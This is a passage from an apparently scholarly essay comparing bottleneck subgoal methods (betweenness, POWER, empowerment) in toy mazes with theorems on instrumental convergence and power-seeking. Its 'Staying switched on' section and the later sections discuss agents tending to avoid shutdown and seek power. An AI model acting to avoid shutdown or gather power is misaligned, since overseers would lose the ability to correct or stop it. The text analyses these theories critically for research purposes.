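In a reply to a reader, Harris says that high POWER means a state is a common "way station" for agents with different goals. He expects an agent's POWER to rise as the agent heads for a junction and fall as it leaves for its goal. He suggests testing this by recording POWER at each state along many journeys.

The seven-state maze allows a small version of this test. Suppose γ is just below 1 and the agent walks from L1 to R2. Its POWER rises at L3, peaks at the door, then falls at R1 and R2. The same happens if its goal is R1 or R3. If the goal is L3 or the door, POWER only rises, and if the goal is L2, it does not change. The prediction therefore holds for three of the six goals, those on the other side of the door.

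But being on the way to many goals doesn't always give a state more POWER. In the limit as γ approaches 1, D has no more POWER than L1, even though it is still on the way to many goals. A lasting loss of POWER requires a move that the agent can't undo. In the seven-state maze the agent can always turn back, so an agent that pursues its final goal to the end finishes with almost as much POWER as it started with. Harris suggests that such an agent should finish with zero POWER, but with uniform rewards between 0 and 1, POWER is never below 1/2, even in a state that the agent cannot leave.

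### A one-way door

We can add such a move by letting the agent step from D to R1 but not back. We also enlarge the right-hand room to six states, each connected to all the others, which brings the total to ten. A farsighted agent in the doorway should cross if the best of the ten states is on the right, which is true for 6/10 of reward functions.

However, crossing lowers the agent's POWER. On the left or in the doorway, the agent can still reach all ten states, so its POWER is 10/11 in the limit. Once it has crossed, it can reach only six, and its POWER is 6/7. The action that is optimal for most reward functions therefore reduces POWER. The detour counterexample in the appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper similarly separates being optimal for most reward functions from having higher POWER.

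As in that counterexample, the two measures suit agents in different situations. An agent that does not yet know its goal should wait on the left, while one that knows its goal should cross in 60% of cases.

Betweenness is highest at R1, a state beyond the one-way door. Because the door is one-way, we count journeys in each direction separately. D now scores 18, for journeys from three states on the left to six on the right. R1 scores 20, because all journeys from the four states before it to the five other right-hand states pass through it. Yet R1 is also one of the states with the lowest POWER. Training the agent to reach R1 would teach it a skill that is useful for most goals, but each use would cut it off from four of the ten states.

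Empowerment again depends on the horizon. At one step it is 2.58 bits in R1 and 1.58 in the doorway, so an agent maximising it would cross. At two steps the agent can reach all ten states from the doorway, so empowerment there is 3.32 bits, while in R1 it is still 2.58, and the agent would not cross. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a desired goal state unless that state is highly empowered. Here, an agent using the longer horizon would miss the best state whenever that state was on the right.

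The disagreement depends on the size of the right-hand room. If the room had 100 states, crossing would be optimal for 100/104 of reward functions, or about 96%, but would still lower POWER slightly, from 0.9905 to 0.9901. If the room had three states, crossing would be optimal for 3/7 of reward functions and would lower POWER from 7/8 to 3/4, so both measures would favour staying on the left.

### A powerful state with no way in

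In the one-way maze, the junction had the most POWER for a farsighted agent, despite a betweenness of 0. Adding a starting state, S, to the original seven states gives a more extreme case. From S, the agent can stay or move directly to any other state, but it can't return once it leaves.

S has a POWER of 8/9 at every discount rate, the highest possible value with eight states. The other states have at most 7/8. S also has the highest empowerment at every horizon, at 3 bits. Its betweenness is 0, like the junction's.

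S has the most POWER of any state in the maze, but it can't be a subgoal for an agent that is somewhere else. For an agent that starts in S, leaving is optimal for 7/8 of reward functions, even though it reduces the agent's POWER. Staying is optimal for 1/8 of reward functions, and stepping to each of the seven other states is optimal for another 1/8. The best first move therefore depends entirely on the agent's goal, whereas in L1 the same first step is optimal for 5/7 of reward functions.

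The measures agree if the agent can also step back to S from every other state. S then becomes a shortcut between the rooms, and its betweenness rises from 0 to 10.5, counting each pair once. The betweenness of L3 and R1 drops to 1 each, and that of the door drops to 0.5. S still has the highest one-step empowerment, and it has the most POWER for any γ below 1. The measures disagreed earlier because there was no way into S, since adding one changed neither its POWER nor its empowerment.

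### Staying switched on

The last variant removes S and adds an off state that the agent can enter from any of the original seven states but can never leave. The off state's reward is another independent draw between 0 and 1. The earlier argument about shutdown applies here, so a farsighted agent does better by avoiding the off state under 7/8 of reward functions.

A farsighted agent that starts in L1 also avoids L2 for 7/8 of reward functions, because it has no reason to go there unless L2 is the best state, so that fraction alone does not show that being switched off is special. But an agent that enters L2 by mistake can leave, and its POWER there is 8/9 in the limit, while an agent that enters the off state gets that state's reward forever, and its POWER is 1/2. On average, the switched-off agent loses 7/18 (about 0.39) of reward per step compared with the best state it could have reached.

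Turner and colleagues draw the same distinction when they discuss their corollary about final states. A robot will tend not to idle forever at a given spot in a room, but it may well pass through that spot. Agents tend to avoid a terminal state completely, because entering it means staying there. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, going left would get the player killed. Few reward functions resemble the game's usual score, but most still make it optimal to go another way, because a living player can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes.

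One-step empowerment also distinguishes the two states, at 2 bits in L2 and 0 in the off state. Salge and colleagues say that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural aversion to death. Betweenness is 0 for both states because neither is on a shortest path between other states. It therefore doesn't show that L2 is harmless and the off state is permanent.

No bottleneck method described so far would produce the subgoal "stay on", because staying on means avoiding the off state, and these methods only find states to reach. The agent is also on throughout a whole region of the state space, while a bottleneck lies at the border between regions. Şimşek and Barto used a simulated playroom with a similar structure, where the agent can press a music button only when the light is on. The states form clusters according to whether the light is on, whether the music is on, and whether a toy monkey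 is frightened. Betweenness is highest where clusters meet, so the resulting skills switch the light on or off, but none keeps it on.

A bottleneck method can send the agent towards danger. If the agent could be switched off only from the doorway, the doorway would lie on six more journeys, one to the off state from each of the three states in each room. Counting both directions, its betweenness would rise from 18 to 24, making it a stronger candidate for a subgoal. The designer could remove the increase by giving journeys to the off state a weight of zero, but would have to know in advance that the state was undesirable.

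### Turning avoidance into a destination

The problem of avoiding certain states can be rewritten as one of reaching a goal. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) does this for planning problems in which an action can have several outcomes. It adds an artificial goal, g, as a possible outcome of every action outside the forbidden states. An agent that enters a forbidden state stays there forever. Assuming that any outcome that remains possible will eventually happen, a policy is certain to reach g if and only if it never enters a forbidden state.

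This conversion lets a planner built for reaching goals solve avoidance problems, but it wouldn't help a bottleneck method. In the maze with the off state, every action in the other seven states could lead directly to g. No state would lie between the agent and g, so the method would find no bottleneck.

The option framework can represent avoidance. For example, a designer could give an option a reward of −1 for entering the off state and have it stop after a fixed time. The limitation is in how discovery methods choose subgoals. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) make a related criticism that existing methods choose subgoals specifying every feature of a state, so each option works only in a narrow region and the agent ends up with too many options. Their algorithm selects a few relevant features for each subgoal, and the resulting options helped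 agents explore quickly in three image-based environments, including the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

A subgoal with fewer features is closer to a convergent instrumental goal such as having money, which is useful in many places. But the usual kind of option stops when its condition becomes true, so it doesn't suit a goal like staying on. That condition is already true when the agent starts, and the agent has to keep it true while doing everything else.

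Acquiring a resource brings about a new condition, and a bottleneck method can find the place where the agent does so. Other convergent instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and keeping one's final goals intact, both on Bostrom's list, involve preventing a change. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Their results suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase straight away, because that would permanently remove options. Bottleneck methods can find such a goal only indirectly, when preventing the change requires going to a particular place, as in the earlier example of the console.

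### When the measures agree

The table lists the states that each measure ranks highest. "Short-sighted" means γ = 0 and a one-step horizon for empowerment.

| Maze | Betweenness | POWER | Empowerment | Which agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states, short-sighted agent | D | L3 and R1 | L3 and R1 | POWER and empowerment |
| Seven states, γ just below 1, two-step empowerment | D | D, very narrowly | D | All three |
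| Seven states, γ approaching 1, four or more steps | D | All equal | All equal | POWER and empowerment, but neither ranks the states |
| Open three-by-three grid, short-sighted agent | Centre | Centre | Centre | All three, without a strict bottleneck |
| One-way door to six states, short-sighted agent | R1 | All six right-hand states | All six right-hand states | All three include R1 |
| One-way door to six states, γ approaching 1, four or more steps | R1 | The left room and D | The left room and D | POWER and empowerment |
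| Starting state S with no way back | D | S | S | POWER and empowerment |
| S with a way back from everywhere, short-sighted agent | S | S | S | All three |
| Off state, γ approaching 1, four or more steps | D | Every state except off | Every state except off | POWER and empowerment |

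## How much depends on which goals are counted?

The calculations for the seven-state maze gave every state the same chance of having the highest reward. Few real agents have goals spread so evenly, and a different distribution of goals can reverse the results. In the version with a one-way door, crossing was optimal for 6/10 of reward functions because six of the ten states lay beyond the door. If each of the four states before the door is twice as likely to be the best as each of the six beyond it, the figure falls to 6/14, or 43%, and staying is optimal more often than crossing.

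A cleaning robot that works only in the left room does not need the doorway. L-Cut, which ignores rewards, could still select the doorway as a subgoal if the robot sometimes wandered through it.

Turner gives a similar warning about convergent instrumental goals in an informal post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In one example, an agent can eat candy now or wait, and waiting lets it choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. Turner calls the waiting state a "bottleneck". If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, a farsighted agent should wait under 2/3 of reward functions. But if only candy ever carries a reward, the agent should never wait.

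The available actions matter too. Turner points out that someone who has to get to a random place on Earth will usually start by driving to the nearest airport, unless they have a private jet that can fly anywhere. Like a second door between two rooms, the jet removes the bottleneck without changing the destinations.

### Random goals

One way to avoid choosing a particular goal distribution is to assume that the agent's goals are random. Thorstad (2024) reports in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that, under assumptions of this kind, only a few values would attract a wide range of agents: keeping options open, keeping one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance.

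Even these biases only make some choices more likely and don't guarantee any of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a later paper by Thorstad, adds two of Gallow's points about the first bias, which is towards keeping options open. An agent that disempowered humanity might lose options, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with. The bias is also weaker than a drive to make those options as secure as possible.

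Gallow's list does not generally include bottlenecks. Walking to a two-way doorway preserves no more options than staying in the room, and going through a one-way door removes some.

Christian Tarsney defends a stronger conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default*. His random agents satisfy three conditions: swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals, no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost never values all outcomes equally. An option gives such an agent more power if it allows every probability distribution over outcomes that the alternative allows, and others besides. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful option. If that option also lets the agent improve on every distribution the alternative allows, whatever the agent's goals are, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

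Survival roughly fits this definition. A destroyed agent can bring about only one distribution over outcomes, and a surviving agent could usually produce the same distribution by doing nothing.

Gallow objects that a similar definition makes the usefulness of power true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also concern what an agent would give up for power. When the agent is almost certain to choose power, it would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. This is a fair reply, but the result applies only when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect, and Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely meet this condition.

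Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options, and an example shows why. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and makes the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and gives each of the rest a probability of 1/12. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the other nine, prefers the first option because it gives an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, prefers the second because it gives 1/4 instead of 1/9. These preferences hold whichever outcome each agent singles out, so ignorance about which outcomes an agent prefers is not enough to rank the two options.

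Tarsney allows an important exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such an agent would find that power attractive whatever its goal, with few exceptions, unless its prospects are already very good or the downsides of seeking power are very large. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world where many agents limit each other's power.

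A strict bottleneck avoids the ranking problem. If the only path to R2 goes through the door, every agent that needs to reach R2 needs the door, whether many outcomes would satisfy it or only a few. But the number of agents that need to reach R2 depends on how rewards are distributed, even when the distribution treats all states alike. Suppose an agent starts in L1 of the original seven-state maze. If one randomly chosen state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the agent has to cross into the right-hand room in three cases out of seven. If one randomly chosen state has a reward of 0 and the others have 1, the agent never has to leave the left room, because at least two of the three states there are as good as any in the maze.

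### What counts as a state

Spreading goals evenly over states also requires deciding what counts as a state. One critic of the power-seeking theorems imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, different sequences of actions always lead to different states, and the environment becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of branches.

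In the two-room maze, suppose the agent has five actions everywhere, including doing nothing, and the state includes a complete log of the actions taken. An agent in the doorway that walks into the wall now ends up in a different state from one that does nothing. Every state can lead to five states after one step, 25 after two and 125 after three. If the log can grow without limit and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, POWER is equal everywhere. Empowerment is also equal everywhere, at 2.32 bits per step of the horizon.

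The doorway also stops being a bottleneck. It becomes many separate states, one for each history that leads there, and each lies only on paths that begin with that history. A bottleneck method that used this graph would have no basis for picking out the doorway.

Turner replies in another post, *MDPs are not subjective*, that we can't choose the states to suit our argument. The way an agent encodes what it observes and does, together with how the environment behaves, determines the MDP. If someone claims that being killed by a ghost in Pac-Man is really "5 googolplex" different final states, we can check whether the agent's encoding distinguishes them, and it does not. Turner accepts that if it did, and reward functions could distinguish them too, optimal policies would tend to let the ghost kill Pac-Man.

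This determines what the states are once someone has built the agent. Designers can still choose between encodings, and that choice can greatly change the counts. In the seven-state maze with an off state, avoiding that state was optimal for 7/8 of reward functions. With 93 distinguishable off states, each with its own independent reward, avoiding all of them would be optimal for only 7/100.

The choice of states matters largely because it changes the goal distribution. If the reward in the logged maze depends only on the agent's location, the agent needs the doorway for the same goals as it would without the log. The log changes the result only when we give each logged state its own reward, which creates many new goals that depend on the log.

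Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* uses a similar example against the power-seeking theorems. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal at least as often as going anywhere else. Thorstad argues that if this prediction is right, there is an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict whether agents will avoid shutdown. The second possibility seems more likely, since an agent with goals in the outside world gains nothing from having many ways to count sheep.

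Betweenness has the same weakness when every pair of states has equal weight. Adding 300 empty storage cells to the right-hand room raises the doorway's score from 20,000 to 80,000, even if no task involves those cells.

John Wentworth, reviewing *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, suggested looking for structure within states instead of counting them. In a real-time strategy game, players can create and destroy units and buildings, so the distant future depends little on their exact arrangement and mostly on a few resource counts. Any player who wants to control something far away therefore has to compete for those resources. Turner agreed with the criticism. On this view, a resource is a kind of bottleneck, because most of an agent's long-term influence has to pass through it. But it is a bottleneck between variables, so a method that looks for narrow points between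 whole states could miss it.

### Usefulness and pursuit

In defining convergent instrumental goals, Bostrom infers what agents are likely to pursue from what would help them. Thorstad separates these two claims and distinguishes them from a third, that many agents would pursue some such goals far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money or power, but few seek power over the whole world.

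The same gap exists for bottlenecks. Suppose a farsighted agent starts in L1 and will break a vase if it steps from the door into the right-hand room. With uniform rewards and no vase, crossing is optimal for 3/7 of reward functions (43%). If the agent values the vase and loses 0.2 of reward at every later step, crossing is optimal for only 15%. If it loses 0.5, the figure is below 2%. In all three cases, the door is the only way to reach R1, R2 and R3.

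A one-time loss of reward at the door would make no difference in the limit as γ approaches 1, because the agent has unlimited time to make up for it. The same reasoning supports the earlier result that agents will prevent shutdown, however complicated it is to do so. That result does not show that an agent would accept a permanent loss of something else it values.

Tarsney considers agents that are averse to seeking power in itself. If such an aversion can be arbitrarily strong, no instrumental goal is certain to attract every agent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should consider an attraction to power just as likely as an aversion, so power could still be the more common choice. That assumption is reasonable for agents with unknown goals, but designers who train an agent to respect limits are deliberately making aversion more likely than attraction.

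Thorstad also doubts that permuted goals reveal much about real agents. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't show that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions creates more permutations that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. He argues that the same is true of an agent capable of learning values in a reasonable training environment. Tarsney's theorem doesn't settle this dispute, and Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

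### From optimal agents to trained ones

Later theorems drop the assumption that agents act optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider any procedure whose choices depend on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if a fixed swap turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. Among the permutations of any setting, at least as many then favour the second set as favour the first. If n different swaps work and no two ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many permutations favour the second set.

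In their Pac-Man example, Pac-Man can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. For an agent that maximises utility, the count is the same as for the three dead ends of the one-way maze, so at least twice as many permutations favour survival as favour death. The same counting applies to an agent that picks an outcome at random, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. It fails for an agent that heads for the ghost whatever its settings.

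The prediction can reverse depending on what the rewards apply to. At the start of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can climb down a ladder or take one of four other actions. If the agent maximises the reward for its first action, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other actions as favour climbing down. But if the rewards apply to later outcomes, and the player will die without climbing down, most reward functions favour climbing down.

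Turner and Tadepalli also ask whether agents will leave the first room, which is a doorway problem. If each possible screen at step 1,000 has its own reward, a perfect planner will usually leave, because there are far more possible screens outside the room than inside. They also consider learning algorithms rewarded only for the keys, swords, torches and amulets they hold at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no change to these rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms could get a sword, and Go-Explore, which explores far better, is probably even more retargetable.

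Doorway options could therefore make an agent more retargetable, since they are designed to get it out of rooms like this one. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce power-seeking agents. Their theorem does not prove this, because it assumes retargetability instead of deriving it from training.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training more directly. They consider all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that the agent learns one of them at random. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour is consistent both with a reward for getting the coin and with a reward for reaching the end.

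Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Shutting down gives the agent a reward only once, while it can return repeatedly to some other states. They swap the shutdown reward with the reward of one such state. Both states are new to the agent, so the swap doesn't affect what was optimal in training. If there are n states to which the agent's discounted visits can add up to more than one, at least n times as many possible goals favour continuing as favour shutdown, so continuing is favoured by at least n/(n+1) of the total. With γ at 0.9, these include any state that the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in.

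This partly answers Thorstad's complaint that the theorems ignore design and training. But training narrows the goals only in states the agent has visited, and for all other states Krakovna and Kramar again treat all permutations as equally likely. The CoinRun experiment gives a reason to doubt that assumption. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, following a simple pattern it had learned in training.

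The theorem also assumes that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. An agent trained in the left room and then let through an ordinary doorway can walk back, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem could apply if the door were one-way.

Turner himself became sceptical of using his earlier results to predict what trained agents will do. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His reason was that the post treats the reward function as the agent's goal, whereas in training, reward is a signal that changes the agent's network. An agent that earned high rewards in training will not necessarily try to maximise reward in new situations. Turner recommended the work on retargetability as more realistic about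 the role of reward.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) extends his caution to that work and to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which assumes that agents learn a goal consistent with their training instead of assuming that they act optimally. The paper argues that it is an open empirical question whether advanced AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

Turner's objection applies less strongly to a strict bottleneck. Any agent that gets from the left room to the right room must go through the doorway, even if it is badly trained, moves at random or has no goal. Training still affects whether the agent goes to the right room.

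## Which subgoals do learned hierarchical agents adopt?

An agent can walk through a doorway on the way to its goal without having the doorway as a subgoal. Agents that use Q-Cut or betweenness do have bottleneck subgoals, but only because their designers programmed them to search for bottlenecks. The success of these methods shows that bottlenecks are useful subgoals, but not that an agent would choose them without being programmed to. Evidence for that has to come from agents or people that were free to choose other subgoals.

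### Agents that are told where to look

Some recent methods are still designed to search for bottlenecks. *Bottleneck-Guided Spectral Subgoals For Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents a method for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and must then reach whatever goal a user sets. The method analyses the recordings to find the environment's main regions and the boundaries between them. States near the boundaries become "keypoints", and the agent builds a graph of which keypoints it can reach from which others. Given a goal, it plans a route through this graph and uses a low-level controller to move from one keypoint to the next.

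The argument for boundary states is that success on a long task often depends on passing through a few narrow places, and an agent that doesn't recognise them may waste time moving around locally or choose unhelpful targets. A theoretical analysis supports this argument under certain assumptions, and the method worked well in navigation and object-handling tasks. Bottlenecks therefore seem to be useful subgoals outside the small mazes of the early work, but here too the designers decided in advance where the subgoals would be.

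*Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains an agent on recordings, but it scores each candidate subgoal by the larger of two estimated distances, from the agent to the subgoal and from the subgoal to the goal. The paper calls this score a "bottleneck" cost, using the word for the harder half of the journey rather than for a narrow place. Suppose an agent in the two-room maze starts in the corner farthest from the doorway, 15 steps away, and its goal is the first cell on the other side, 16 steps away. If the distance estimates are accurate, the lowest-cost subgoal is the midpoint of the journey, seven steps short of the doorway.

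### The best hierarchy for a set of tasks

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, ask which hierarchy is best for an agent that will face a known set of tasks in an unpredictable order. They divide the state space into regions and give the agent an option for each way of leaving a region. They score each division by the fraction of all deterministic policies possible with those options that would solve every task by the shortest path. They prove that the division with the highest score also minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts an agent needs to find the right policy by trial and error.

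If an agent with four actions guesses each move of a particular ten-step route to the doorway, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right. If it also has an option that takes it to the doorway, it has a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly, and the same option works for all 100 goals in the other room. The disadvantage is that the agent has a fifth choice to consider wherever it can start the option, even when its goal is nearby.

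Solway and colleagues used all the shortest-path problems in an environment as their tasks. In a four-room maze, the best division separated the rooms at the doorways. The expected number of attempts was 685 with this division and 65,947 with the worst of the four they compared. In a separate simulation, an agent with options for reaching the doorways learned much faster than one with no options. An agent with options for reaching corners learned more slowly than either.

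This supports bottlenecks more strongly than the success of a bottleneck method does, because the score is not defined in terms of bottlenecks. However, the candidates were limited to options that lead out of a region, so the subgoals were always next to a border. The result also depended on which of several equally short paths the agent was assumed to take. For some choices of paths, the best division of the four-room maze included an extra region, a single cell near the centre of a room. Solway and colleagues regarded this as an accident of the chosen paths, so they sampled 100,000 sets of paths and used the one whose traffic best matched the betweenness of the connections. That choice is reasonable, but it makes agreement with bottlenecks more likely.

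### What people choose

Solway and colleagues then tested whether people divide up a new environment in the same way. In the first experiment, 40 people learned their way around a small town with ten locations. They never saw a map, only which three locations were next to each one. They then chose a site for a bus stop, knowing that they would have to make deliveries between random locations and could ride to the stop from anywhere. After an adjustment for chance, people made one of the two bottleneck locations their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others.

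The best site for a bus stop is the one with the shortest average distance to the possible destinations, which need not be a bottleneck. In this town, the bottleneck locations also had the shortest average distances, so we can't tell from the experiment which property people were responding to.

The next two experiments used a town with a single bottleneck between two regions and didn't mention bus stops. Ten people named locations on the shortest route between two points, in any order, and tended to name the bottleneck first. They also tended to choose it when asked for just one location. Another 21 people judged whether a given location was on the shortest route, and answered faster when it was the bottleneck. Solway and colleagues conclude that people plan the crossing between regions first and fill in the details later. A simpler explanation for the naming results is that the bottleneck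 is the safest answer for anyone who knows that the route crosses town but hasn't worked out the rest. The response times are harder to explain this way.

The last experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, in which some starting positions have two equally short solutions, one that crosses between the puzzle's three main regions once and one that crosses twice. Of 35 participants, 17 used the single-crossing solution more often and seven the double-crossing one. The participants therefore tended to avoid the extra bottleneck, as one would expect if every subgoal takes some effort to remember.

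Correa and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, centre their theory on that effort. They model people as choosing subgoals that make individual actions easier to plan, and in a large experiment the model predicted people's choices well. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, say those choices agreed best with betweenness. They also mention evidence that people form subgoal preferences in environments where all states are equally central, which they attribute to differences in the rewards or tasks.

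### Shorter planning and faster exploration

In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) looked for the set of options that lets an agent compute the value of every state in the fewest sweeps. Each option leads from one particular state to another. Choosing the best set is NP-hard even when moves always succeed, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. For small mazes, they found the best set by trying every possibility.

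In a four-room maze, the best options started near the four states with the highest betweenness but ended at the goal. An option from a distant doorway to the goal gives the doorway its correct value in the first sweep, and later sweeps spread that value to the neighbouring rooms. Options starting at high-betweenness states did almost as well as the best set, especially when the agent was limited to a few options.

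Even the best starting point for an option need not be the door, as the seven-state maze shows. If the goal is R2, an agent with no options needs four sweeps to compute all the values, because L1 and L2 are four steps away. Adding an option from the door to R2 reduces this to three sweeps. An option from L3 to R2 reduces it to two, because L1 and L2 are next to L3, and D is close enough to the goal to get its value in two sweeps without an option. The best starting point is the one that lets the remaining states get their values in the fewest sweeps, and such a point can exist in an open grid with no bottlenecks.

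An agent exploring an unfamiliar environment benefits from different options. In *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019) treat an agent that has not yet found any reward as moving at random, and try to reduce its *cover time*, the expected number of steps it takes to visit every state. Their algorithm gives each state a number, chosen so that neighbouring states have similar numbers. It then adds options in both directions between the states with the highest and lowest numbers, and repeats the process until the agent has enough options. Eight such options reduced the cover time of a four-room maze from 1,094.8 to 672.0, compared with 695.9 for eight "eigenoptions", which come from a related method.

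In the seven-state maze, the first pair of options would connect L1 or L2 with R2 or R3, the states farthest from the door. The agent still walks through the door while following one of these options, but it never has to choose the door as a target. If we add the new connection to the graph, the door's betweenness falls from 9 to 2. These options help because they take the agent past the bottleneck without stopping there to choose its next move, as it would after a doorway option.

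### Options learned from reward alone

The calculations above identify options that would be good for an agent to have. A more direct test is to let an agent learn its own options and see where they end. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) made this possible with a method that needs no subgoals. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent uses the task reward to learn each option's policy, when to end the option and which option to use next. The agent becomes more likely to end an option in states where a different option has a higher estimated value.

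"The Option-Critic Architecture" tested agents that learned options, which are multi-step behaviors, in a four-room maze where each move failed with probability 1/3. After 1,000 episodes, the goal moved from the east doorway to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, agents with options adapted faster than two kinds of agent without them. Whether an agent had four options or eight, they were more likely to end near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways were useful.

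This result is the best-known sign of agents finding bottlenecks on their own, but it is weak evidence because the first goal was itself in a doorway and the agent had only one goal at a time. Bacon and colleagues also noticed that training for reward tends to shorten options, since single-step actions are enough to solve any MDP, so they added a small bonus for continuing an option in their Atari experiments. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives a stronger warning that options trained this way will tend to disappear in the long run.

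*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) introduced a common remedy, the "deliberation cost", which sets a margin by which another option must be better than the current one before the agent switches. This makes options last longer, but it doesn't favour any particular place for them to end. If the deliberation cost is high enough and the agent has only one task, the agent does best with a single option that does the whole task. Jinnai and colleagues similarly point out that in planning, if any option is allowed, the best one for a single task is the optimal policy.

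Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, show why the shortening happens. Training moves towards a rule under which an option continues only if its value exceeds the state's value. The state's value is that of the best option available there, so no option can exceed it, and under this rule every option ends after one step.

Liu and Jing then tested whether the length of the options mattered, using the original four-room maze. In a version with a penalty of 1 per step, agents with one, two, four and eight options averaged 962.5, 821.4, 377.2 and 117.4 steps to reach the goal. When every option was forced to end after a single step, the averages were almost the same, at 963.2, 822.3, 384.4 and 122.5. Adding options therefore helped about as much even when no option lasted long enough to reach a subgoal.

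Liu and Jing trace the improvement to a flaw in how the options learn. In each state, an option tends to commit to the first action that seemed good and never tries another. A typical option is stuck with a wrong action in about three-fifths of states. Adding options helps because it lowers the chance that all of them are stuck with a wrong action in the same state, from 59% to 4%. With the original reward, an agent with a single option needed 306.7 steps, but only 55.4 if it tried random actions a tenth of the time during the second half of training. An agent with eight options and no such exploration needed 56.4.

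These results concern an agent with a fixed goal, so they don't explain why Bacon and colleagues' agents adapted faster when the goal moved. But they undermine the idea that those agents did well because they had discovered doorways. The agents' options may have ended near doorways only because they were partway through learning to end everywhere.

### Rules for ending an option

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) responded in *The Termination Critic* by giving options a separate objective for when to end. It rewards an option for ending in a predictable state, by minimising the entropy H(X|o), where X is the state in which option o ends. In their experiments, options came to end in a small number of frequently visited states. Unlike option-critic's rule, this objective ignores the task's rewards, so changing the goal need not change where options end.

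However, predictability alone does not favour bottlenecks. An option that always ends in the same corner has an entropy of 0, and so does one that always ends in the doorway. Any preference between them must come from where the agent tends to go.

Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020), in *Diverse Exploration via Infomax Options*, could not reliably reproduce the termination critic's results. Their own objective, based on variety, maximises the mutual information between the option the agent chooses and the state where that option ends, given the state where it started. This quantity is closely related to empowerment, but the agent increases it by changing when options end.

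One experiment used a four-room maze with two nearby goals worth 1 and a distant goal worth 2. An agent with four options found the distant goal in most of ten trials, while an agent without options always went to a nearby one. In the best trained agent, one option ended mainly in the right-hand rooms and another mainly in the left-hand rooms. In an agent trained with a version of option-critic, three options ended in overlapping areas and the fourth never ended.

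The variety objective discourages an agent from learning several options that end at the same convergent instrumental goal. Four options that reliably end in four different states provide 2 bits of information, whichever states those are. If two of the options both end in the doorway, the information falls to 1.5 bits.

### Subgoals inside sequence models

A sequence model, such as a large language model, is a neural network trained to predict the next item in a sequence. Nobody gives such a model a list of options, but it may represent subgoals internally if they help it predict what comes next. Li and McClelland trained small models to produce shortest paths through graphs with 8 or 15 states. When several paths were equally short, the training data included them equally often. They then looked at which of the equally short paths the models produced for pairs of states that were not in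 the training data.

The models chose the path with the highest average betweenness more often than chance would predict. The effect was small, but it appeared in every training run, in two types of network, and when some of the models had to find paths through graphs they had never seen. It was strongest early in training, when models sometimes put high-betweenness states into paths where those states didn't belong, and it weakened as the models improved.

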